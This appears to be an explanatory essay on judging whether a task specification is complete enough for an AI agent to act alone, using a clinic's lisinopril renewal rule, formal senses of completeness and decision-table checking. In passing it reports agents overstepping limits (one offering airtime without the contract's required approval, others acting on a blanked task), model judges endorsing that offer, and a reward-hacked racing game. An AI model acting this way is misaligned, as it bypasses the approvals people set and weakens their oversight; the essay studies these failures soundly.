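# How to Tell Whether a Task Specification Is Complete Enough for an Agent to Act Alone

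## Task specifications and what it means to let an agent act on one alone

A task specification is the set of instructions, conditions and limits that sets out what an AI agent should do. It can be a paragraph in a prompt, a clinic's written procedure or a mathematical formula. There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's Claude models, adopts a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Under this definition, a system that opens a patient's record, applies the clinic's rule and sends a prescription renewal to the pharmacy is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to renew the prescription is not.

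An agent acts autonomously when it can act without a person approving each action beforehand, though someone may still be available. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver" whom the agent calls on only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for something the user has reserved. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. At both levels, most actions take effect before anyone has looked at them, so the quality of the specification matters a great deal.

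### A rule for renewing a blood pressure drug

Suppose a clinic gives an agent this rule:

> Renew lisinopril if the patient has taken it for at least six months and the last recorded blood pressure is below 140/90. If the last recorded pressure is 140/90 or higher, refer the patient to a clinician.

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a standard type of drug for high blood pressure. The two numbers in 140/90 are the pressure during a heartbeat and between beats, in millimetres of mercury. The threshold is sensible because stage 2 hypertension begins there in the 2025 US guideline, which recommends starting treatment with two drugs at that level, according to Patient Care Online (2025). A patient who reaches it on lisinopril may well need a change of treatment, so a clinician should see her.

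The rule looks precise because an agent can look up every condition in the record and the rule allows for escalation, which means passing a case to a person or asking a question instead of acting. A case is one combination of input and circumstances in which the agent must decide what to do. If three patients have all been on lisinopril for years and each has a last recorded blood pressure of 128/82, the agent renews all three prescriptions under the rule.

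The first patient is pregnant. A current US label, RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), has a boxed warning to stop the drug as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected, because drugs of this kind can injure or kill the developing fetus. Under the US guideline, as reproduced in Guideline Central's *High Blood Pressure*, people who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy should not receive ACE inhibitors, and slides from the American Heart Association class that treatment as "Harm". Yet the US label's "Contraindications" section, which lists the conditions under which nobody should give the drug, covers angioedema (a dangerous swelling), allergy and certain drug combinations, but not pregnancy. The Canadian equivalent, Searchlight Pharma's *Product Monograph ZESTRIL (Lisinopril tablets USP)* (2023), does list pregnancy as a contraindication, together with intending to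 become pregnant and not using adequate contraception. So a clinic that tried to fix its rule by copying the US list of contraindications would still renew this patient's prescription.

The second patient's reading is three years old. It is a genuine reading, and it is below the threshold, but it is very weak evidence about her pressure today. Real refill rules often contain some limit on age. A standing order from UCSF, the University of California, San Francisco, requires a primary care visit within the last 12 months, or whatever interval the plan from the last visit set. Emergency room visits do not count, and an overdue patient gets a refill of up to three months so that she has time to see her provider. (Even this is a limit on visits. A patient whose doctor saw her about a sprained ankle and never took her blood pressure would meet it.)

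The third patient phoned the clinic last month to say she no longer wanted to take lisinopril. Nobody has told the pharmacy, so its computer still sends a renewal request. Her refusal is in a note of the call, but the rule depends on two other fields of the record. A drug label would not help here, because nothing is medically wrong with the renewal.

Pregnancy, the age of the reading and the refusal are all unmentioned conditions, meaning facts that affect which action is right but that the specification doesn't mention. The clinic's rule also omits the periodic checks of kidney function and blood potassium that the US label calls for in everyone who takes the drug.

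### Why a clerk can work from a thin rule

If a clerk who had worked at the clinic for ten years were given the same rule, all three patients would probably be fine. The rule would be just as incomplete, but the clerk would fill in what it leaves out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a worker and a robot that are each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. The worker's contract does not mention vases, and the robot's reward includes no penalty for breakage. When a vase turns up in the path, the worker walks around it, but the robot ignores it and knocks it over. They argue that the worker behaves differently because law and custom add implied terms to the written contract. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or at least feeling ashamed. Economists call an agreement that covers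 every possible state of the world a complete contingent contract, and people routinely manage without one. An order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

Organizations work in much the same way. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, draw on decades of workplace research, including Orr's study of copier technicians, who kept machines running partly through stories about breakdowns that the official documentation did not cover. They argue that an AI system gets only the procedure, while the organization also relies on exceptions and its memory of past repairs. One of their examples is a customer service policy of showing empathy before discussing a solution. Staff learn that this makes customers angrier when they only want to know how much their refund will be, but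 nobody writes that down.

The clerk also has people nearby who may notice what the instructions leave out. An essay on software specifications from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how teams used to discover missing requirements because a reviewer noticed an odd input, a tester found a path nobody had described, or a senior engineer kept half the requirements in his head. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that a human developer who remembers past decisions will object when a new request contradicts them, while a language model without that history accepts the request as valid.

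Current language models have far more background knowledge than the robot in the vase example, which had only a reward function. Any leading model can explain why lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy. That knowledge probably helps the first patient, provided that the agent looks at the part of the record where the pregnancy appears. It helps the third patient much less. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) observes that context an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect its results. If the notes of phone calls are not among the agent's files, medical knowledge will not reveal that the patient has refused the drug.

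An agent also has to use its background knowledge to recognize when to pause. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested this in a rather extreme way, by replacing the task description with "xxxx" while agents were in the middle of tasks in simulated environments, such as an online shop. The history and the available actions stayed the same. A clerk with a blank instruction sheet would ask what the job was, but some of the agents' responses acknowledged that the task information was missing and then went ahead with an action anyway. Agents do ask in ordinary use. When Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13% of the reasons it stopped. But a clinic cannot assume that an agent will ask whenever it needs to.

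The contrast is between workers who know the company and workers who don't, whether they are people or machines. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents into simulated organizations for a working day and then had professionals do the same jobs. Participants working without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the requirements and got through 6.2% of the workdays without a failure. The simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, so these scores are a lower bound on what they could do. Still, the average agent did better than the participants on everything except discretion, where the two were about level. The professionals were competent, but they lacked time in the company. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks lacks it too, at every renewal.

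### Four faults that look alike from outside

When an agent does the wrong thing, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

**The specification doesn't cover the case.** This is the problem with all three patients. Sometimes the gap is easy to see. A patient who has taken lisinopril for four months and has a pressure of 128/82 meets neither clause of the rule, so the agent has no instruction. The gap is hidden with the pregnant patient because the agent does have an instruction, which is to renew. Agents can complete tasks despite such gaps. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, agents completed slightly more tasks (by 0.5 percentage points) when researchers removed a constraint than when they gave full instructions, but every run completed without the constraint failed the check for it.

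**The specification is ambiguous.** Here a clause refers to the relevant fact but has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a patient's pressure was 134/84 at the clinic in March, and yesterday she uploaded a reading of 148/92 from a cuff at home. If the home reading counts as the "last recorded" one, the agent should refer her; if not, it should renew. Context can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified only when the request and the available context together fail to settle which actions the user intended. If another clinic document defines a recorded pressure as one taken by staff, the agent can decide what to do, even though the wording is ambiguous on its own. Ambiguous wording also gives the agent something specific to ask about, but in *AM-Bench*, agents' task completion rate was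 5.2 points lower with an ambiguous constraint than with a missing one.

**The specification is wrong.** It covers the case clearly but prescribes something its author did not want. If someone at the clinic had typed 160/100 instead of 140/90, the agent would renew the prescription of a patient at 152/94 whom the clinic meant to refer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game and rewarded for points. It scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. A search for missing instructions would not have caught either mistake. Such mistakes are also hard to diagnose afterwards. The O'Reilly essay points out that faithful work from a flawed specification looks coherent and may pass every check that came with the specification.

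There is no sharp line between a rule that is silent about something and a rule that is wrong. One could call "last recorded pressure" a wrong condition because the clinic should have written "pressure recorded within the last year". It is more useful to say the rule is silent about the age of the reading, because whoever repairs it will then look for a fact that nobody thought of instead of adjusting the numbers already there.

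An agent can fail to follow a specification that is correct. In one CoworkerBench task, the agent works as a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a show along with an advertiser's slot. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the sales manager's written agreement before anyone offers a replacement. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 offered the airtime without that agreement in two of three runs. Agents showed the same general pattern across eleven models, passing 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical but 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from the people around the work, such as whose approval the agent needed.

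That example also shows that these faults can be hard to tell apart. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge each of the two faulty workdays three times, without the list of requirements. All 30 verdicts were favourable. In 19 of them, the model described the unapproved offer and endorsed it, in one case on the grounds that the slot was the director's to schedule. Similarly, someone who sees only that a pregnant patient has received lisinopril can't tell whether the rule failed to mention pregnancy or the agent ignored a rule that explicitly excluded pregnant patients. Adding a clause to the rule would fix only the first problem.

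### Removing the person who approves each action

Suppose a nurse at the clinic currently reviews every renewal before it goes out. She stops the one for the pregnant patient because she sees the chart, even though the rule doesn't tell her to. While she is there, an incomplete rule mostly takes up her time. Once the agent acts alone, whatever she was adding has to come from the specification, the agent's own knowledge, or an escalation when one is needed.

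There are good reasons to remove her from this job. Most renewals are dull, and a person who approves hundreds of them may stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals among the open problems of the approver role. Utah is already testing AI prescription renewals in a pilot that began with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state's experiment had grown to several companies by October.

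People seem to stop approving each action as they get used to an agent. Claude Code requires the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving to monitoring. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the users were completing the specification while the agent worked.

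That works poorly in the clinic, though it can be a reasonable way to write software, where the person watching usually knows what the program is for and can often undo a bad change. Nobody is watching when a prescription renewal goes out at night, and the patient may have been taking the tablets for weeks before anyone notices a mistake. Familiarity is also a poor guide to rare cases, because five hundred uneventful renewals are weak evidence about the first pregnant patient if none of them was for someone who was pregnant.

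So the clinic needs a better reason for its decision than that things have gone well so far. It has to settle what evidence of a complete specification would justify removing the person who approves each action. "Complete" has several exact senses, and a rule can satisfy one while failing another. Whichever sense the clinic chooses, rereading the rule more carefully will not be enough, because nothing in its wording points to a pregnancy, a reading taken three years ago or a phone call last month.

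## What completeness can mean

Writers on specifications use the word "complete" for at least four properties. A specification may prescribe an action for every case (coverage). It may rule out every program its author would not want (strength). It may be enough, together with some facts about the world, to achieve a stated goal. Or it may take account of everything that matters to the people concerned. The clinic's lisinopril rule has none of these properties. One extra line would give it coverage, but the agent would still renew the prescriptions of the pregnant patient, the patient with the three-year-old reading and the patient who has refused the drug.

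### Coverage

A specification has coverage if it prescribes an action for every case its own variables can describe. The lisinopril rule has two variables: how long the patient has taken the drug and her last recorded blood pressure. A coverage check tests only combinations of these two.

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the standards behind 5G mobile networks, defines the idea formally. It treats a specification as a set of state machines, each with states and rules for moving between them when a message arrives. For a state *s* and a message *m* that can arrive in it, Δ(*s*, *m*) is the set of next states that the specification allows.

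- If Δ(*s*, *m*) has exactly one member, the case is well specified.
- If it has no members, the case is a gap.
- If it has two or more, the case is a fork.

At the clinic, *s* is what the patient's record contains, *m* is a renewal request from the pharmacy, and the possible next states are "renewed" and "referred". For a patient who has taken lisinopril for five years and whose last blood pressure reading is 128/82, the set is {renewed}. The set is empty for the patient from the previous section who has taken it for only four months, and for someone with no reading on file.

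Strictly speaking, coverage excludes only gaps. If an agent is to act alone, the rule must also have no forks, because two agents could both follow a forked rule and treat the same patient differently. The rule has a fork for the patient whose blood pressure is 134/84 at the clinic and 148/92 at home.

A blood pressure reading of 150/85 can be a gap or a fork, depending on what "below 140/90" and "140/90 or higher" mean. If both numbers must qualify for a phrase to apply, the reading satisfies neither clause and is a gap. If one number is enough, it satisfies both and is a fork. Any clinician would say that one high number makes the reading high, but the clinic has to write that down.

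Someone has to write a new rule to close a gap, whereas a fork needs a narrower version of the rules that already apply. Some gaps and forks need no repair. Dang and colleagues set aside cases that can never arise and cases in which every interpretation of the text leads to the same outcome. If the clinic's first prescription always lasts six months, a request at four months may never come. If the home reading had been 130/80, it would not have mattered which of the two readings counted as the last.

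A specification also needs to cover the case where nothing happens, which is easy to forget. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) requires software that controls physical processes, such as aircraft systems, to have a defined behaviour for every possible input in every state, and also for the absence of any input over a given period. The lisinopril rule fails on this point too. If no clinician replies to the agent's referral, the agent has no further instruction, and the patient eventually runs out of tablets.

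An early formal notion of this sort is "sufficient completeness", which John Guttag and James Horning introduced in the 1970s for data types. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) gives a small example in which every container is either the empty container or the result of adding an element to an existing one. These two operations are the "constructors". The specification also has a "remove" function. It is complete with respect to its constructors because the axioms make any expression containing "remove" equal to an expression that uses only the constructors. There is also only one such expression, so removing an element always has exactly one answer.

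For each of the three troublesome patients, the set is {renewed}, so they are well specified. Leveson makes the general point about her own coverage conditions, which ensure that the software always has something to do next, but not that anyone has stated all the assumptions about its environment.

A tidy rule may make omissions harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who had none. Both novices and experts failed to use information that their diagrams left out, although the experts could be expected to know it.

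### Strength

Strength is how much wrong behaviour a specification rules out. The idea belongs to work that began in the 1980s and led to *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991), which set out criteria for finding errors in requirements. On this view, as Leveson later put it, requirements should distinguish the desired program from any undesired program that somebody might build instead. Of all the programs the clinic might install, a complete rule would allow those the clinic wants and no others.

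Programmers often write specifications that look thorough but fail this test. In *Specifying Reusable Components*, Polikarpova, Furia and Meyer (2010) discuss a standard software library's "push" operation, which puts a new item on top of a stack. Its specification requires the new item to be on top afterwards and the number of items to have increased by one. Both conditions are correct, but a program could scramble all the other items in the stack and still meet them.

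They also discuss an operation that stores a value in a table under a key. Its specification did not define what should happen when the key already had a value. Some versions in the library replaced the old value and others did not allow replacement, but all of them met the specification.

The lisinopril rule has both weaknesses. "Renew" does not specify how many tablets to prescribe, and nothing in the rule forbids an agent from tidying up the rest of the patient's medication list. If the patient still has refills on an earlier prescription, one agent might replace it and another might add a second, leaving her with twice the supply. "Refer" has the same problem, because an appointment in three months counts as a referral even for a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

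Coverage and strength are independent. If the clinic's only rule were "send the pharmacy a reply to every request", it would cover every case, but an agent could comply by always replying "no". The clinic could instead specify every detail of what happens to patients who have been on the drug for five years and have no rule for anyone else.

A stricter rule would not help the clinic with the pregnant patient. The current rule already allows only one action in her case, which is to renew her prescription. An agent that noticed the pregnancy and referred her instead would break the rule, so the rule forbids the program the clinic wants. Adding detail about tablets and refills would make the rule stricter, but the agent would still have to renew her prescription.

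Leveson regards complete strength as probably unattainable, since only the thing itself would be a complete specification of the thing. She settles for a specification that separates desired from undesired programs in the respects that the designers and customers care about. She calls this "sufficiently complete", which is close to Guttag and Horning's term but has a different meaning. The standard is sensible, because the clinic presumably doesn't mind how the agent formats its message to the pharmacy. But somebody has to know what the clinic cares about before anyone can judge the rule by this standard.

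### Adequacy to a goal

The clinic did not write its rule for the sake of having a rule. It wants patients to keep getting a drug that works for them, and one can ask whether following the rule achieves that. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this question a precise form in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave recalls that the two of them felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their condition is:

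> S, K ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entail", so R is true in any situation where S and K are both true. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions from the 1997 paper, explains what the letters stand for.

- **R, the requirement,** describes the world as the customer would like it to be.
- **K, the domain knowledge,** describes the world as it is anyway, whatever the machine does. Each statement in K is a domain assumption.
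- **S, the specification,** also describes something the customer would like to be true, but in terms that a machine can act on directly.

The difference between R and S matters because an agent cannot act directly on most of what people want. The clinic cares about the pressure in the patient's arteries today, but the agent has access only to a number in a file, so K has to connect the two.

Suppose R is "whenever the clinic renews lisinopril, the patient's blood pressure is currently below 140/90". The argument that the rule achieves this goes as follows:

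1. The agent renews only if the last recorded reading is below 140/90. (This comes from S.)
2. The last recorded reading is recent. (K)
3. If a recent reading is below 140/90, the patient's present pressure is below 140/90 too. (K)
4. So whenever the agent renews, the patient's present pressure is below 140/90. (R)

The argument is valid, but step 2 is false for the patient whose reading is three years old, so the conclusion isn't guaranteed. Her pressure may be 165/100 by now. Checking whether the agent followed the rule won't reveal the fault, because the agent did follow it. A coverage check won't reveal it either, because 128/82 has exactly one prescribed outcome, however old the reading is.

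The clinic can repair this by moving the assumption from K into S. If the agent may renew only on a reading from the last 12 months, it has to check the reading's age, which the clinic had taken for granted. K still has to include the claims that a patient's pressure stays roughly the same for up to 12 months, which is not true of everyone, and that the dates in the record are right. But someone can now examine these claims and judge whether they are good enough.

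If S and K contradict each other, they entail every R, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose S requires a clinician to answer every referral within an hour, but K includes referrals arriving at night, when no clinician works. The clinic could then "prove" that its rule prevents all strokes. For this reason, Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, ask for a second proof that the specification and the domain knowledge are consistent. Informally, the specification must not require the machine to do something the world makes impossible.

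### What the people concerned want

R was also written by someone, who may have forgotten something. The requirement above covers only blood pressure. The pregnant patient's pressure is below 140/90, so renewing her lisinopril satisfies R, and the same may well be true of the patient who has refused the drug. Even if the clinic proved the entailment and confirmed every assumption in K, both patients would still get the tablets.

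Zowghi and Gervasi, who write D where Zave and Jackson write K, say that an engineer can use the entailment to discuss whether S is complete with respect to R, but not to learn whether R is right. They contrast completeness with consistency, since a careful reader can find a contradiction between two clauses within the document, while completeness is relative to something outside it. They cite the software engineer Barry Boehm, for whom a complete requirements document has nothing left "to be determined", no undefined objects and no missing information. A reader with only the document can look for undecided points and undefined terms, but to tell whether anything is missing, she needs to know what ought to be there.

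Zowghi and Gervasi's solution is to check each version of the requirements against the one before it, back to the customer's original statement of need. If every check passes, the final specification satisfies that statement. This breaks one very large proof into manageable pieces, but it doesn't establish that the original statement is correct. They leave that to the customer, or to the analyst who first interviewed the customer.

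Their worked example is an automatic gate for a company building, and the stated need is that only authorized persons can enter. They don't question whether this is the right statement. A gate that never opens would satisfy its literal wording. The statement also doesn't mention letting people out during a fire, which the security officer would surely want if asked.

A specification can't establish its own completeness. If the clinic added the sentence "this rule covers everything that matters to our patients", that claim could be false, depending on what matters to the patients. People also disagree and change their minds. The clinic's manager may want fast renewals, a clinician may want to see certain patients first, and the woman who phoned last month wanted to stop taking the drug. The rule may have been complete for her before that call and then become incomplete, even though nobody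 had edited it.

### The catch-all clause

Now suppose the clinic adds one line to its rule:

> Otherwise, refer the patient to a clinician.

This is a catch-all clause, a final rule that applies whenever no other rule does. It closes every gap at once, so the agent now refers both the patient who has taken lisinopril for four months and the patient with no reading on file. The catch-all doesn't resolve forks, because it never applies when two other clauses both do.

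Adding this line is cheating in one way, because the person who adds it doesn't have to know anything about the cases it covers. "Otherwise, renew the prescription" would close the same gaps. With either line in place, a search will find no gaps, but that is no longer evidence that anyone thought the cases through. The clinic could even delete the rest of the rule and refer everybody, which would cover every case but leave the agent with nothing to do.

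The catch-all line is still good design, because the clinic's aim is to treat patients properly rather than to pass a coverage check. Nobody can list every case in advance, and Leveson wants a robust system to respond appropriately to the unexpected. Whether a catch-all is appropriate depends on what happens to a patient nobody had in mind. Referral is usually safe if a clinician reads the referrals and the patient has enough tablets to last until then. To avoid hiding gaps in the other rules, the clinic can look for them before adding the catch-all, then keep a list of the requests that reach it. A long list would suggest that the ordinary rules need work.

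The catch-all doesn't help when an ordinary rule applies to a case it shouldn't. The pregnant patient meets both conditions of the first clause, so the agent renews and never reaches "otherwise." The same goes for the old reading and the refusal. A catch-all refers a case to a person only if it looks unusual in terms of the rule's own variables, and none of these three patients does.

To handle the pregnant patient correctly, the clinic has to change when the renewal clause applies. If it only adds "refer any patient who is pregnant" to the existing clauses, a pregnant patient at 128/82 satisfies one clause that prescribes renewal and another that prescribes referral. The agent then has two conflicting instructions instead of one wrong one. Zowghi and Gervasi warn more generally that adding requirements to make a specification more complete can make it less consistent. To avoid the conflict,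 the clinic would have to state that the pregnancy clause takes priority, or add "and is not pregnant" to the conditions for renewal.

### Missing records and the closed-world assumption

"And is not pregnant" is harder for an agent to check than it looks. If the agent finds nothing in the part of the record where a pregnancy would appear, it might conclude that the patient is not pregnant. That conclusion relies on what logicians and database designers call the closed-world assumption, that whatever the records do not contain is false.

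The assumption is reasonable for some records. A train that isn't in the timetable doesn't run, because the railway draws up the timetable and puts every train in it. The clinic's list of its own appointments is similar. Pregnancy is different, because the clinic doesn't decide who is pregnant and may find out late. A patient may not know yet herself, or may have told only a midwife at another hospital. An empty field means only that nobody has entered anything, so the patient could still be pregnant.

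In Zave and Jackson's terms, the closed-world assumption is a domain assumption. Suppose the specification S is "renew only if the record shows no pregnancy" and the requirement R is "no pregnant patient gets a renewal". S guarantees R only if the domain knowledge K includes "every pregnancy among our patients is in the record". That statement is obviously false once written down, but people usually don't write it down because treating an empty field as a "no" doesn't feel like making an assumption.

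Leveson's specification language for control systems deals with a similar problem by requiring every variable that describes the state of the controlled process to include "unknown" among its possible values. Each of these variables is set to "unknown" when the system starts up. Inputs can also become "obsolete". In her example of a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a certain altitude, an altimeter reading becomes obsolete if no new message arrives for two seconds. She introduced these values because many accidents have come from assuming that nothing changes while the computer is idle.

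The clinic could do the same by recording pregnancy as "yes", "no" or "unknown" and treating a blood pressure reading as obsolete after, say, 12 months. If pregnancy can only be "yes" or "no", an empty field is treated as "no" and a coverage check finds nothing wrong. Adding "unknown" makes the check find a gap until someone decides what the agent should do in that case. The catch-all also becomes more useful, because a patient whose pregnancy status is unknown no longer satisfies the condition "is not pregnant" and so goes to a clinician.

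If the pregnancy field is empty for most patients, the agent will refer most patients, so the clinic would probably want to limit the condition to people who could be pregnant and let the agent ask them. The value "unknown" is also available only for facts that the specification mentions, so someone must first have thought to include pregnancy. It would not have helped the patient who phoned to refuse the drug unless the clinic had already thought to record refusals.

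### The four senses side by side

| Sense of "complete" | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The agent has an instruction for every case that the rule's own variables can describe. | Whether the instruction is right, and whether facts outside those variables matter. Forks need a separate check. |
| Strength, if complete | No program that the authors would recognize as undesired can comply with the rule. | Bad behaviour that the authors did not think of or asked for by mistake. |
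| Adequacy to a goal | The goal is met whenever the agent follows the rule and the domain assumptions are true. | Whether the assumptions are true, and whether the goal leaves anything out. |
| What the people concerned want | The rule takes account of everything that matters to them. | How to establish this, since the text cannot show it and people's wishes change. |

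## Checking that every case has exactly one prescribed action

Coverage is the easiest of the four properties to check. If a rule has definite conditions, a computer needs only the rule and a list of the values that each variable can take. The usual format is a decision table, in which each row pairs some conditions with an action. (Medical researchers have put clinical guidelines into this format too.) There are two checks:

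- **Coverage.** Join the conditions of all the rows with OR. The result must be true in every case. Where it is false, no row applies, and the rule has a gap.
- **Disjointness.** Take two rows with different actions and join their conditions with AND. The result must be false in every case. Where it is true, both rows apply, and the rule has a fork.

### The lisinopril rule as a table

Let A stand for "the patient has taken lisinopril for at least six months" and B for "the last recorded pressure is below 140/90". Suppose the clinic has decided that one high number makes a reading high, so that 150/85 no longer causes trouble. The rule then has two rows:

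- If A AND B, renew.
- If NOT B, refer.

For coverage, (A AND B) OR (NOT B) must always be true. This simplifies to A OR (NOT B), which is false when A is false and B is true, as with the patient who has taken the drug for four months and has a pressure of 128/82. For disjointness, (A AND B) AND (NOT B) must never be true, and it can't be, because it requires B to be both true and false. So of the four combinations of A and B, one has no prescribed action and none has more than one.

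This assumes that every patient has a reading. If "no reading on record" is a possible value, there are six combinations:

| Time on lisinopril | Last recorded pressure | Prescribed action |
|---|---|---|
| At least six months | Below 140/90 | Renew |
| At least six months | 140/90 or higher | Refer |
| At least six months | No reading on record | None (gap) |
| Under six months | Below 140/90 | None (gap) |
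| Under six months | 140/90 or higher | Refer |
| Under six months | No reading on record | None (gap) |

The rule went from one gap to three because the list of possible values got longer, even though nobody edited the rule. The reliability of a coverage result therefore depends on how complete that list is.

Forks can disappear from a table in a similar way. Business software often uses decision tables in a standard notation called DMN, where each table has a "hit policy" for rows that overlap. Under the "first" policy, which *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) uses in its examples, the software takes the first row that matches, so every case gets at most one action even if the rows conflict. If the clinic added "if pregnant, refer" at the bottom of its table, a pregnant patient at 128/82 would match the renewal row first and get her tablets. With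 that row at the top, she would see a clinician. It is safer to check the rows for overlaps before applying the "first" policy, so that somebody chooses the order deliberately.

### Checking without listing every combination

Listing combinations works for six rows, but each new yes/no condition doubles the number of combinations. Twenty conditions give 1,048,576, or about 3.5 billion if each can also be "unknown".

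A tautology checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in every case, can avoid the list by working backwards. For the lisinopril rule with two yes/no conditions, it supposes that neither row applies and follows the consequences:

1. The referral row doesn't apply, so the pressure is below 140/90.
2. The renewal row doesn't apply either, although the pressure qualifies, so the patient has taken the drug for under six months.
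3. Nothing contradicts this, so the checker has found a gap and can print it as an example.

If every line of reasoning had ended in a contradiction, the rule would have covered every case. The method can still take exponential time in the worst case, but a contradiction often appears after a few steps, and the checker can then skip every combination that shares it.

A program that handles only AND, OR and NOT treats "under six months" and "at least five years" as unrelated statements that might both be true. It may then report a fork between two rows that no patient could match at once. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can rule this out because it also handles arithmetic. To check coverage, one runs the solver to search for values that make every row false. Any values it finds describe a gap, and if it proves that there are none, the table has coverage.

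### What two review teams missed

The best-known test of these checks used the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996) ran a tautology checker on a revised version of the document, which consisted largely of tables. Two teams had already reviewed it carefully, one of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including Labaw, and the other of engineers who maintained the software.

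The checker started with 36 tables that give the value of an output under each condition. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, and all 17 were gaps. Nine of them arose because the tables covered only two of a variable's three possible values. Three more arose because some tables were not updated when the number of steering phases grew from three to four.

Heitmeyer and colleagues explain why the reviewers had left gaps but no forks in these tables. A reader can spot a fork from the table alone, but to spot a gap they must know all the values a variable can have. The A-7 document gave those values elsewhere or, in several cases, not at all. The missing blood pressure reading is the same kind of mistake. A reader who sees "below 140/90" and "140/90 or higher" side by side will probably think the two phrases cover every case.

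The checker found 57 overlaps in the larger tables, which define how the aircraft's software moves from one mode to another. These tables had 700 rows between them, and 54 of the overlaps were in the weapons table. A few were probably harmless because the events involved could never happen. Many of the others originated in the prose documents that engineers had partly based the tables on.

One overlap was in the navigation table, which ran to more than 14 pages. Suppose the software is in its "Inertial" mode and the Doppler radar becomes available while all of the following hold:

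- an alignment stage is incomplete;
- the mode setting is ground alignment;
- the latitude is between 70 and 80 degrees;
- nobody has entered the aircraft's present position.

When a particular event occurs under four conditions, one row moves the software to "Airborne Alignment" and another moves it to "Doppler Inertial". Two programmers could both have followed the document and produced software that navigated differently. A reviewer could easily miss this, since each row makes sense by itself and the conflict arises only in that combination of event and conditions.

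The analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time. By contrast, reviewers checked the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant for gaps and overlaps by hand, as part of a certification that cost over 40 million US dollars. The software engineer David Parnas observed that these simple checks took too much of the reviewers' time and distracted them from harder safety questions. The best reason for the clinic to use a checker is probably that a nurse who doesn't have to look for missing combinations has more time to think about patients the table doesn't describe.

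Asking a language model to review the rules is not a good substitute for checking them mechanically. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) planted structural faults in rule sets of different sizes, and mechanical checks found every fault. When a set of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, model reviewers found it in only two or three of ten attempts.

### False alarms

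Two of the 19 errors reported in the first A-7 experiment were false alarms. An earlier report on the same work, *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer and Labaw, 1993), explains that the tool handled only true/false variables and so lacked the information to recognize these two cases as correct. It also credits a colleague, P. Clements, with the observation that coverage need not hold when variables depend on one another. For example, if the clinic added "age of the reading" to its table, a checker might report a gap for patients who have no reading on record and whose reading is over a year old. No such patient can exist, but someone has to enter that fact as a domain assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the checker will miss a real gap.

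With two false alarms in 19, a person can look at each one. That wouldn't work for a table that produces hundreds of false alarms, because people stop reading reports that are usually wrong.

### Timeouts and memory

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson built a similar checker for specifications written as state machines and applied it to large parts of TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of possible collisions. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the checker found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

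The approach grew out of criteria that Leveson helped publish in 1991. One of what she calls robustness rules requires a response to every possible input. This becomes a check that the conditions on the transitions out of a state, joined by OR, are always true. Her timeout rule requires a response when no input arrives. That case is easy to leave out of a decision table because the rows usually begin with something happening. For the clinic, the rule would mean adding a row such as "if no clinician has answered the referral within two working days, phone the duty doctor".

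Rules that refer to the past are harder to check. In 2024, Menghi, Balai and colleagues, in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, studied them in Simulink, a program that engineers use to model control systems. Their illustration is a table for a car with three rows:

- If the throttle is positive, the speed goes up by the throttle's value.
- If the throttle is negative, the speed goes down.
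- If the previous speed was 160 km/h, the new speed must be below 160.

A car travelling at 100 km/h with the throttle at zero matches no row, so the table has a gap. At 160 km/h with a positive throttle, one row requires the speed to rise and another requires it to fall.

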